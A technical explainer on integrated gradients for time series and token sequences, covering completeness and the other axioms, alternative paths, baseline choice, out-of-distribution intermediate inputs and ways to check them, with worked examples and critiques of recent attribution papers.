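# Integrated Gradients for Time Series and Other Sequences: Implausible Paths and Temporally Aware Alternatives

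## What integrated gradients computes on a sequence

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network by giving each number in the input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to that output. The score is relative to a baseline, a reference input that the user picks, often all zeros. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on images, text and molecules. Other researchers have since applied it to time series such as heart recordings and intensive-care records. The formula uses the network's gradients at inputs partway between the baseline and the real input. For sequences, these intermediate inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, and several variants of IG are designed to address this.

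Suppose a classifier receives $T$ time steps of $D$ variables, where $x_{t,d}$ is the value of variable $d$ at time $t$. A hospital model might receive 48 hourly readings of 30 vital signs and laboratory values, or 1,440 numbers. The classifier returns one probability per class, but an attribution explains a single number, so the user has to pick one. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) uses the probability of the class that the model predicts, written $F(x)$ here. The attribution has the same shape as the input, with one score for each variable at each time step.

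### From one gradient to an average of gradients

The gradient at the input gives, for each value $x_{t,d}$, the rate at which the output changes when that value moves a little and all the others stay fixed. In a linear model, coefficient times value is a sensible measure of contribution, and gradient times value is the natural analogue for a network.

The gradient does not capture a variable's contribution where the output has flattened. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the variable gets no credit, even though it alone moved the output from 0 to 1.

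IG instead collects gradients all the way along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

The factor in front is the distance this value travels from baseline to input. The integral is the output's gradient with respect to that value, averaged over the line. $\alpha$ marks progress along the line, and all $T \times D$ values advance together, so at $\alpha = 0.3$ each has covered 30% of its own distance. In the ReLU case, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in output.

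With a zero baseline, which Jang and colleagues describe as the usual choice for time series, the intermediate inputs are $\alpha x$, the entire series shrunk towards zero. Because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between each value and its baseline, a value equal to its baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) mentions the same problem in images, where the black pixels of a blackbird can get zero attribution if the baseline is black.

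### A product of two values

The smallest interesting example is a sequence of two values, such as one variable at two time steps, and a model that multiplies them, $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(1,1)$. If only one value changes from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0.

The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. On the straight line both values equal $\alpha$, so

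$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 0.5,$$

and the same calculation gives $\mathrm{IG}_2 = 0.5$. IG splits the credit evenly, $(0.5, 0.5)$.

For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) \approx (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

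In code this is a loop, or one large batch, of ordinary gradient calls. For the product model the gradient at point $k$ is $k/m$, and each value's attribution works out to $(m+1)/2m$:

| Points $m$ | Attribution of each value | Sum (true value 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.510 | 1.02 |

The sum overshoots because this rule samples the far end of every interval, where the product's gradient is largest. Sampling the middle of each interval would give 0.5 with a single point, since the gradient here grows linearly along the line. The gradients of trained networks are seldom linear. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a recurrent translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear. Captum, a widely used library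 of attribution methods for PyTorch, defaults to 50. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* reference page, the default rule is Gauss–Legendre quadrature, and users can switch to a left, right, midpoint or trapezoid sum. Gauss–Legendre quadrature spaces the points unevenly and weights them to integrate smooth curves accurately.

### Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance

In the product example the attributions add up to the change in output. They always do, and the name for this is completeness: the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. The reason is the chain rule, which Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, write out step by step for heart recordings. As $\alpha$ increases, the output changes at the rate

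$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big) = \sum_{t,d} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,(x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $F(x) - F(x')$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The right side becomes a sum with one term per input value, and each term is that value's IG.

The textbook theorem requires a function with continuous derivatives everywhere, but networks with ReLU or max pooling have kinks. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point this out and state a version of the theorem that covers deep networks. Kinks rarely matter in practice because a line normally crosses them at isolated points, but it can also run along one. For $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with the same input and baseline as before, the two values are tied at every point of the line, so the gradient is undefined throughout.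 A flat stretch of a series under max pooling can produce such ties.

Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one value and their outputs differ, that value gets a non-zero attribution. IG satisfies this because the factor in front of the integral, input minus baseline, is zero for every unchanged value, so those values get zero attribution. By completeness, the attributions sum to the difference in outputs, so the changed value's attribution must equal that difference.

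Implementation invariance requires that two models which give the same output for every input get the same attributions. IG uses only the gradients of the function, and two programs for the same function have the same gradients wherever those exist. (On a tie they may not. Written as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with the common convention that ReLU has slope 0 at zero, the maximum gives $(0, 1)$; code that splits ties evenly gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, connect IG on kinked networks to IG on smoothed copies of them, and smoothing the ReLU in this example also leads to the even split.)

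DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer, lack this property. Sundararajan and colleagues show that both methods can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. IG guarantees identical attributions only if two models give the same output for every possible input. Two models can match on every series that a hospital will ever record and still get different IG attributions, because their outputs differ somewhere on the straight line from the baseline to the input.

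### Other paths

Nothing in the derivation of completeness depended on the line being straight. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The attribution of value $i$ along that path is the gradient times the path's rate of change:

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

On the straight line, the rate of change is the constant $x_i - x'_i$, so it can be moved outside the integral, which gives the IG formula. Summed over $i$, the integrand is again the rate at which the output changes, so the attributions again add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. This holds for every smooth path and also for paths with corners, since Lundstrom and colleagues require only a continuous path made of smooth pieces. Such an attribution can be computed by multiplying the gradient at each point by the step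 to the next point and adding up the results, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*.

The split does depend on the path. Suppose that in the product model the second value lags behind the first, along $\gamma(\alpha) = (\alpha, \alpha^2)$. The first value now gets $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = 1/3$ and the second gets $\int_0^1 \alpha \cdot 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 2/3$. The total is still 1, and the model, input and baseline are unchanged.

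Implementation invariance also holds, provided the path does not depend on how the model was coded. The 2017 paper derives sensitivity from completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this step is valid only for monotone paths, on which each value moves in one direction or stays still. For example, let $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$, so that only $x_1$ differs and the output rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the path raises $x_2$ to 1, then raises $x_1$ to 1, then returns $x_2$ to 0. The output stays at 0 for the first two steps and rises to 1 on the third. So $x_2$ gets all the credit, although it ends where it began, and $x_1$ gets none, which violates sensitivity even though completeness holds. A path through real recordings can fail in the same way because its values go up and down.

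The original axioms do not single out the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy a short list of axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. The first claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem in which costs never fall as demand grows, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that it fails for networks unless one adds a further axiom. They also credit Lerma and Lucas with showing that other single paths meet the full list. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recover uniqueness with a stronger condition that combines symmetry and monotonicity. Without that condition, a user can choose another path, and completeness and implementation invariance do not determine which. Whether one path explains the model more accurately than another is an empirical question, as Kim and colleagues say of their own variant.

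### Signed and unsigned attributions

A positive IG attribution means that the value raised the chosen output relative to the baseline, and a negative one means that it lowered the output. The sign therefore depends on which output is explained. In a two-class model the probabilities sum to one, so explaining "survives" instead of "dies" flips every sign. Explaining the predicted class for each patient and then averaging over patients mixes attributions for "survives" with attributions for "dies", whose signs have opposite meanings.

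An unsigned attribution gives the strength of an influence but not its direction. Many methods built for time series produce only unsigned attributions. Taking absolute values makes IG scores unsigned too, but it breaks completeness. For example, scores of 1 and −0.8 sum to an output difference of 0.2, while their absolute values sum to 1.8. Adding the signed scores of all variables at a time step gives a single score for that step and preserves completeness, but opposite influences cancel, so a step with strong influences can score near zero.

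Ranking points by signed score or by absolute value also changes which ones count as most important. Jang and colleagues removed the 10% of points that IG ranked highest for a model that predicts death using MIMIC-III, a public set of intensive-care records. The model kept its original prediction in 85.5% of cases under the signed ranking and 97.4% under the absolute ranking, although the scores being ranked were identical. Removing points of the same sign pushes the output in one direction, while the effects of removing points of mixed sign partly cancel. On a measure that removes points one at a time and adds up every change in output, the absolute ranking had the larger effect, at 0.342 compared with 0.248 for the signed ranking. Readers of a published comparison therefore need to know which ranking it used.

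### Text

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words stored as integers. IG can't be applied to these integers directly, because the model has no gradient with respect to them and there is no token halfway between token 512 and token 513. The network's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the rest of the network is a function of these continuous values. The path therefore runs between embeddings. IG produces one score for each embedding coordinate, and Captum's *FAQ* recommends adding up each token's scores to get one score per token. Completeness still holds because the sum only groups the terms.

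Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline. They acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid input to a text network, but argue that it is a reasonable choice because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. For their translation model, they zero the embedding of every token except the start and end markers.

The same method works for coded event histories. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, feed a model diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory tests as tokens. The embedding of a test is the sum of a vector for the kind of test and a vector for the range its result fell in. They compute attributions for the combined vector, so a token's score doesn't separate the test from its result. They chose IG partly for its computing requirements, which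 they describe as independent of sequence length. The number of gradient calls doesn't depend on length, but each call takes longer on a longer record.

### Computing it in practice

1. Choose the output and hold it fixed. For a classifier this means one class, usually the one predicted at the real input, even if another class leads partway along the path. Decide also between the probability and the logit, the raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attributions on the logit, while Jang and colleagues use the probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$, so the probability version draws most of its content from the stretch of the path where the model is undecided.

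2. Choose the baseline and record its output. Captum uses zero if the user supplies none. The attributions explain the difference from $F(x')$, and they account for $F(x)$ itself only when $F(x')$ is close to zero.

3. Choose the number of points. Fifty is a reasonable start, and a recurrent or otherwise strongly nonlinear model may need several hundred; Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret* tutorial uses 500 for a classifier of film reviews. If memory runs out, process the points in smaller batches before cutting their number. Recurrent networks on a graphics card may also raise an error in evaluation mode, which goes away when one disables the cuDNN acceleration library.

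4. Add up the attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. Captum returns the gap as a "convergence delta". If it exceeds a few per cent of the difference, increase the number of points. Where the two outputs are nearly equal a percentage means little, and the absolute gap is the figure to look at.

A small gap does not guarantee accurate scores, because errors can cancel. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the exact attributions are $1$ and $-1$. The 2017 sum with a single point gives $2$ and $-2$, which are twice the correct values but still add up to the correct total of zero. Checking that the individual scores stay the same when the number of points is doubled is therefore worthwhile. The test covers only the numerical accuracy of the integral, since every path from the baseline to the input passes it, whatever inputs lie along the path.

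## How to tell whether the path leaves the data

Checking completeness can't show whether the inputs on the path look like real data, so separate checks are needed for two problems. First, some intermediate inputs may be implausible, so their gradients come from a region where training did little to shape the model. Second, even if every intermediate input is plausible, the partial derivatives may measure a change that never happens in the data, such as one temperature reading changing while the reading from a second sensor on the same pipe stays the same. A different path can avoid implausible inputs but may not fix the second problem.

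An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training data. The support of the data is the set of inputs that the data source can produce.

### Implausible inputs on the path

The straight path from a zero baseline multiplies the whole series by a single factor $\alpha$, so the ratio between the values at any two time steps stays the same. If the main peak of a heartbeat is ten times as high as the small wave before it, the peak is still ten times as high as that wave at $\alpha = 0.1$. Only the amplitude changes, so a point on the path is plausible if the data contain series of that point's amplitude.

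Suppose every training series is one cycle of a sine wave with an amplitude between 0.9 and 1.1, and a user wants to explain the model's output for a wave of amplitude 1. The path enters the training range only at $\alpha = 0.9$. Of 50 evenly spaced points on the path, 44 have an amplitude that never occurs in training.

Suppose also that half of the waves start by rising and half by falling, and that a classifier distinguishes them. Its logit for a rising wave of amplitude $a$ is $10a$.

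| Amplitude on the path | Probability of "rising" | Share of the total change so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50000 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.73106 | 46.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.95257 | 90.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99988 | 99.98% |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 100% |

Nearly all of the attribution comes from amplitudes outside the training range. This often happens with a confident classifier, because its output is flat around real inputs. If the user explains the logit instead, the share from outside the range falls to 90%, because the logit grows evenly with the amplitude. The total attribution is the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and for a flat line, so it also depends on an input that never occurs.

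In this example, the implausible points don't distort the attributions. The logit's gradient is the same at every amplitude, so the part of the path below 0.9 gives each time step the same share of the attribution as the part above it. But another classifier could give the same outputs between 0.9 and 1.1 and rely on quite different time steps at 0.3, and its IG attributions would differ.

Independent noise is a more extreme case. In a series of 100 independent values from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the sum of the squared values, or squared length, averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. Halving a typical series reduces its squared length to 25, more than five standard deviations below the average. The chance that a real series has a squared length that small is below one in ten trillion. Each halved value looks normal by itself, because halving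 moves it closer to the most common value, but all 100 are unlikely to be so small at once. Points beyond about $\alpha = 0.85$ stay within two standard deviations of the average squared length, so only the last part of the path looks like data.

The fault is mild when real series vary a lot in amplitude and the baseline is a typical series. If the sine waves in training had amplitudes anywhere from 0 to 1.1, every point on the path would be an ordinary wave. Electronic health records can come close to this. *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* (2019) uses as its baseline a patient with the same measurements at the same times, but with every value at the population median, which normalisation sets to zero. Halfway along the path, a potassium reading that was two units above the median is one unit above it, and many patients have such a reading. With a zero baseline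 in raw units, the path from a body temperature of 37 °C would pass through 18.5 °C.

Even then, the noise example applies to the small fluctuations. Halving the input may leave a realistic slow trend, but it also halves the measurement noise, so the result may be smoother than any real recording.

Jang and colleagues also object that the path from zero never changes one part of a series relative to another, so IG can't capture how the output responds when a temporal pattern breaks. Fixing this can make the path less plausible, because a series with a broken pattern is often less plausible than one at reduced scale.

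### Plausible inputs, but an arbitrary split

A path can stay entirely within the data and still produce attributions that the data do not determine. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July 2026, constructs such a case. In its simplest form the input has two time steps, and in the data the second value always equals the first, $x_2 = x_1$. The two models are

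$$f_1(x) = x_2, \qquad f_3(x) = x_2 + (x_2 - x_1).$$

The bracket is zero on every real input, so the models agree there. They also agree along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, because each point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ satisfies $x_2 = x_1$. If series with $x_2 = x_1$ occur at all sizes, every point on the path is plausible.

The gradient of $f_1$ is $(0, 1)$ everywhere, and the gradient of $f_3$ is $(-1, 2)$. Each value increases by 1 along the path, so IG gives $(0, 1)$ for $f_1$ and $(-1, 2)$ for $f_3$. Both pairs add up to 1, as completeness requires. But under $f_3$ the first value appears to lower the output, and the second appears to raise it by twice as much as under $f_1$.

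The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ describes a change in $x_1$ alone, but in the data $x_1$ and $x_2$ always change together. The data therefore fix only the sum of the two partial derivatives, which is 1. Any model of the form $x_2 + c(x_2 - x_1)$ fits the data equally well, and its attributions are $(-c,\ 1 + c)$. With $c = 100$, they are $-100$ and $101$.

The value of $c$ in a trained network depends on details of the training. In a linear model, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would favour $c = -0.5$, which spreads the weight evenly and gives attributions of $(0.5, 0.5)$. Readings in real series are rarely exact copies, so real data contain some information about $c$. But if $x_2$ differs from $x_1$ by only about 0.01, the outputs of models with $c = 0$ and $c = 1$ also differ by only about 0.01, and ordinary prediction error can hide that difference. Regression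 with two nearly identical predictors has the same problem.

A new path doesn't help here. If a linear model has coefficients $g_i$, the gradient is the same everywhere and comes out of the path integral:

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 g_i \, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha = g_i\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

The attributions for $f_3$ depend only on the endpoints, so every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives $(-1, 2)$, even one that passes only through recorded series. TIMING, the variant that keeps random segments at their true values, gives the same answer. The path matters only when values interact, because in any model that adds up separate functions of each value, each attribution is the change in that value's own function between the endpoints.

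Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) tested this on genetic data in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, comparing straight-line IG with a path that runs from one observed person's genotype to the next. They simulated a disease with 30 known causal variants and measured how well each method recovered them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ranking scores about 0.02. With 2,000 simulated people and variant effects that add up, the new path scored 0.62 and IG scored 0.61. When the variants interacted, the new path scored 0.57 and IG scored 0.31.

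### What the preprint measured

In the preprint, $f_3$ breaks the rule of on-manifold evaluation, which requires two models that agree on the support of the data to get the same attributions. This is much stricter than implementation invariance. A second rule, conditional separation, requires a value to get zero attribution whenever it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known.

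The preprint tests several methods on three models. The first and third are versions of $f_1$ and $f_3$ with adjustable coefficients. The second, $f_2$, uses both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and in its data $x_1$ only partly determines $x_2$. According to the preprint, $x_1$ should get a score of zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$ and a positive score under $f_2$.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ under $f_1$ | Under $f_2$ | Under $f_3$ |
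| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient at the input | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| IG | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal IG | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Temporal IG, an extension of IG to sequences, gives the same scores as IG. KernelSHAP estimates a value's contribution by switching combinations of inputs on and off. The first four methods in the table all give $x_1$ a non-zero score under $f_3$.

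The numbers add little to the algebra. The plain gradient scores imply that both coefficients have an absolute value of 0.5. The IG scores are these gradients multiplied by about 0.8, the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. The preprint defines its models with formulas, so the table confirms the derivation but doesn't show how often trained networks behave like $f_3$.

The last three methods avoid the non-zero score by replacing a value with a plausible one. FIT and WinIT draw the replacement from a model of the data, and Dynamask gets it by blurring the series around that value. But they can also miss a real effect. Under $f_2$, where $x_1$ does affect the output, FIT and WinIT give it a score of 0 and Dynamask gives it 0.01. The preprint still describes these methods as the most promising starting point, although on these three models a method that always returned zero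 would do as well as FIT and WinIT.

### Should the first value get zero?

One can reply that $f_3$ does depend on $x_1$. Suppose the two values come from sensors that normally agree, but the first fails and reads 0 while the second reads 1. Then $f_1$ is still 1, but $f_3$ rises to 2. An engineer who wants to know how a broken sensor would affect the forecast needs to see the $-1$, because an attribution of zero would hide the risk.

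The test that the preprint proposes for explanations on real data supports this reply. If an explanation assigns $x_1$ no direct influence, changing $x_1$ while holding the rest of the window fixed should leave the forecast unchanged. For $f_3$, changing $x_1$ does change the forecast, so the zero attribution required in the preprint would fail the preprint's own test.

Giving zero to $x_1$ but not to $x_2$ is also hard to justify. Because the two are equal, neither gives further information about the output once the other is known. Applied literally, conditional separation therefore gives zero to both, although the output changes by 1. The data give no reason to prefer the attribution $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$.

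No attribution method can meet all three requirements here: values that a formula does not contain get zero, the attributions add up to 1, and the model is evaluated only on the manifold. Under the first two, the model $x_1$ gets $(1,0)$ and the model $x_2$ gets $(0,1)$. But the two models agree on all data, so on-manifold evaluation requires their attributions to be equal. IG meets the first two requirements but evaluates the model off the manifold. An even split of $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every model that fits the data would instead give nonzero attributions to unused values.

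So the right attribution depends on what the user wants to know. IG's attribution for $f_3$ correctly describes how the formula responds to each value separately, which matters for sensor faults, missing data and tampering. But it is a poor guide to which patterns in normal recordings lead to the output, because those recordings do not determine how to split the attribution among the values.

For normal recordings, the joint score of values that move together is safer to use than their individual scores. If we add a third value that varies independently, so that the model is $x_2 + c(x_2 - x_1) + x_3$ and the input is $(1,1,1)$, the attributions are $(-c,\ 1 + c,\ 1)$. The first two add up to 1 for any $c$, and the third doesn't depend on $c$. Summing over a short stretch of closely linked time steps, or over duplicate sensors, therefore gives a number that the data can support and preserves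 completeness, but it makes the explanation coarser.

### Checking a path

The easiest check is to plot the intermediate inputs, converted back to the original units, over a few dozen real series. Six values of $\alpha$ are enough to begin with, for example 0.02, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Every panel needs the same vertical axis. Plotting software usually rescales each panel to fit its contents, and since $\alpha x$ has the same shape at every scale, automatic scaling would make all six panels look identical.

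The check should cover every input channel, including those that carry no measurement. Many clinical models also receive a flag that is 1 if someone took a reading and 0 if not. On the path from zero, this flag takes values such as 0.4, which have no meaning. The baseline in the 2019 health-record study avoids this by keeping the pattern of measurements fixed and changing only their values.

A plot can miss a problem that involves many values at once, as in the noise example, so the next step is to score the path points. The simplest scores are the amplitude, the variance and the average size of the change between consecutive readings, which can be compared with the same statistics for real series that the model did not train on. A model of the data can then provide a further check. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses this approach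 on inputs that other explanation methods produce, but not on IG paths. It estimates the density of the real series and treats a low density as a sign of an OOD input. It also computes the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two whole sets of series are.

With a zero baseline, low density is the wrong thing to look for. In the noise example, density is highest at the zero series, so it rises all the way from the real input to the baseline. The log density is 37.5 higher at half scale than at the input, even though a half-scale series will practically never occur. Distance to real series is also misleading, because a half-scale series is about 11.2 from a typical training series, closer than a new real series, which is about 14.1 away.

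Reconstruction models compress a series and rebuild it, and a large error suggests that the series is unusual. These models can also miss unrealistic points on the path. A flat line is easy to rebuild, and in principal component analysis, a linear reconstruction model, halving an input reduces the squared error to exactly a quarter of its original value when the data have mean zero.

One can fix this problem by comparing each score with the range of scores for held-out real series and flagging any score above or below that range. The maximum mean discrepancy does not have this problem, because it grows whenever two sets differ. To use it, one can scale a few hundred real series by the same $\alpha$, compare them with a few hundred other real series at full scale, and repeat for several values of $\alpha$.

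*Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (Fouladi and Rahmani, 2026) proposes a different test, which uses the discriminator of a generative adversarial network, but leaves it to future work. The discriminator is trained to tell real series from the artificial ones that the network's generator produces. A generator that imitates the data well will seldom produce a series at a tenth of the normal scale, so the discriminator may not learn to reject one.

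Once it is clear which part of the path is implausible, the remaining question is how much of the attribution comes from there. The signed total up to any point is the output at that point minus the output at the baseline, so plotting $F(\gamma(\alpha))$ shows it without any gradients. But opposite contributions cancel in this plot, so for $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and the input $(1,1)$ it would show a flat line at zero. It is therefore better to add up absolute contributions at each step:

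$$c_k = \sum_{t,d} \left| \frac{\partial F(\gamma_k)}{\partial x_{t,d}} \,\big(\gamma_{k+1} - \gamma_k\big)_{t,d} \right|$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the $k$-th point on the path. Computing IG already produces these gradients, so the plot takes almost no extra computation. If the implausible part of the path supplies 5% of the sum of all $c_k$, it can't change the explanation much. If it supplies 95%, as it easily can for a confident classifier, it helps to compare the scores from the implausible part with those from the plausible part. Similar rankings of the time steps suggest that the model behaves much the same in both. If the rankings differ, the explanation depends on model behaviour that the data did little to shape. The scores from the plausible part can't replace the full attribution, because they explain only the small change in output that happens there.

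*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) examines IG in a language model this way, plotting the size of each token's gradient at several points on the path from all-zero embeddings. Near the baseline, at about $\alpha = 0.01$, the gradients are large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, with influence decaying roughly exponentially through the text. The paper links this to attention sinks, language models' tendency to attend heavily to the first tokens regardless of content. Partway along the path, function words such as "and" often have the largest gradients. In an example where the model must predict a word such as "liberal" or "conservative", the resulting attribution weights early tokens heavily and obscures "Columbia", the token that the paper considers decisive.

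The plots show clearly why IG goes wrong in that example. The paper's broader conclusion, that IG performs poorly for language models, also relies on a benchmark in which IG did worse than the paper's own methods. The paper says only that the distortion near zero "likely" contributes to that result. The same plot may look quite different for a time-series model, particularly if zero corresponds to an average series.

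None of these checks detects an arbitrary split between linked values, because every point on the path can still be real data. You can look for such a split by predicting each value from its neighbours in time and from the other variables. Where the prediction is nearly perfect, the data contain very little information about what happens when that value changes alone. You can then train the model several times from different random starting weights and compare the attributions. Niwarthana and colleagues did this with five sets of starting weights in their genetic study, and the IG rankings had an average correlation of 0.52. Retrained models can differ for many reasons, so a low correlation doesn't identify the cause. But if the scores of two linked values vary between models while their sum stays the same, the split is arbitrary.

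### How far the path lies from real data

No published work appears to measure how far IG's intermediate inputs lie from real time series. Jang and colleagues write that these points "may lie in OOD regions", and Fouladi and Rahmani write that they often do. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of straight paths from zero, but they report OOD scores only for the values that replace removed readings in a test. The case for replacing the straight path in time series therefore rests on plausible reasoning and on the alternatives' benchmark scores.

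The closest measurement comes from the genetic study by Niwarthana and colleagues, which used genotypes and brain scans from 217 people, with 1,654 genetic variants each, to predict Parkinson's disease. They argue that every path through a space with so many dimensions leaves the data to some extent, and that this matters only if the gradients are also less stable there and the attributions change as a result. They measured departure from the data, gradient stability and change in attributions for both the straight path and their own path through observed genotypes.

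| Quantity | Straight path | Path through observed genotypes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative log-likelihood, summed along the path | 41.7 | 12.3 |
| Mean distance to the nearest observed genotype | 287 | 0 |
| Mean size of the gradient | 2.81 | 1.12 |
| Variance of the gradient from step to step | 0.87 | 0.09 |

Less probable inputs have a larger negative log-likelihood. The variant rankings from the two paths had a correlation of 0.41, and the top 100 variants overlapped by 38%. In this model, the straight path goes through less probable inputs, where the gradients are larger and less steady, and produces a substantially different explanation.

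The second path's distance is zero by construction, and only at the observed genotypes it connects, since the points between them are also unobserved. Real people in the cohort differ from their nearest neighbor at an average of 198 variants. If the figure of 287 counts differences in the same way, points on the straight path are about one and a half times as far from the nearest observed person as a real person is. Genotypes also take only three values per variant, so every fractional value is impossible, whereas a blood pressure halfway between two real readings is usually another possible reading. The size of the effect in genetic data is therefore weak evidence of its size in a heart recording or a hospital chart.

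## Changing the baseline or the shape of the path

A user can bring the path closer to real data by changing its baseline or bending it. Completeness still holds because one unbroken path runs from the baseline to the input. Completeness fails if every value gets its own path. Suppose that in the product model $F = x_1 x_2$ each value moves from 0 to 1 while the other is already at 1. Each value then gets an attribution of 1, so the attributions add up to 2, although the output rises by only 1. Niwarthana and colleagues measured this error in their genetic model. With 50 points, an estimator that moved one variant at a time missed the true total by 0.38 on a normalised scale, while IG missed it by 0.011.

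### Choosing a baseline

The baseline is the series that the real one is compared with. An all-zero baseline is sensible for rainfall or website visits, where zero means that nothing happened, but it makes no sense for blood pressure in raw units, since no living patient has a reading of zero.

Many pipelines first standardise the data by subtracting each variable's training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then represents the mean, so a zero baseline is the same as a mean baseline. Another common step is to rescale each variable to the range from 0 to 1. Zero then represents its lowest value in the training data, which may be an extreme reading.

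A mean or median baseline compares a patient with a typical one. For a skewed variable such as creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the median is safer because a few very ill patients pull the mean upwards. But both baselines hide the effect of normal readings, since a value equal to its baseline gets zero attribution.

The median baseline in *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction*, the 2019 health-record study, leaves the flags for missing readings unchanged, so they also get zero attribution. But the model does use the flags, since its score for predicting death fell from 0.867 to 0.858 without them (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A doctor's decision to order a test can therefore change the prediction without appearing in the explanation.

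When signals oscillate, their mean may not be typical. The rising and falling sine waves in the earlier example average to a flat line, which looks like neither wave.

Expected gradients avoids artificial baselines by computing IG from many real examples and averaging the results:

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\!\left[(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha\right]$$

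The attributions add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the examples, so they explain why this output differs from the model's usual output. Averaging over examples need not take more compute than ordinary IG, because each gradient call can use a newly drawn example and a random $\alpha$.

Each path now starts at a real series, but it is still a straight line and can leave the data between its endpoints. In the earlier sine wave example, suppose the training amplitudes lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and the input is a rising wave of amplitude 1. A path from another rising wave stays within the data, but the output hardly changes along it. A path from a falling wave of amplitude 1 shrinks the wave to a flat line and then grows it into a rising wave, so 90% of the path lies outside the training range. Nearly all of the averaged attribution comes from paths that start at falling waves. Two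 heartbeats whose peaks fall at different times cause a similar problem, because the midpoint of the path between them is a recording with two half-height peaks.

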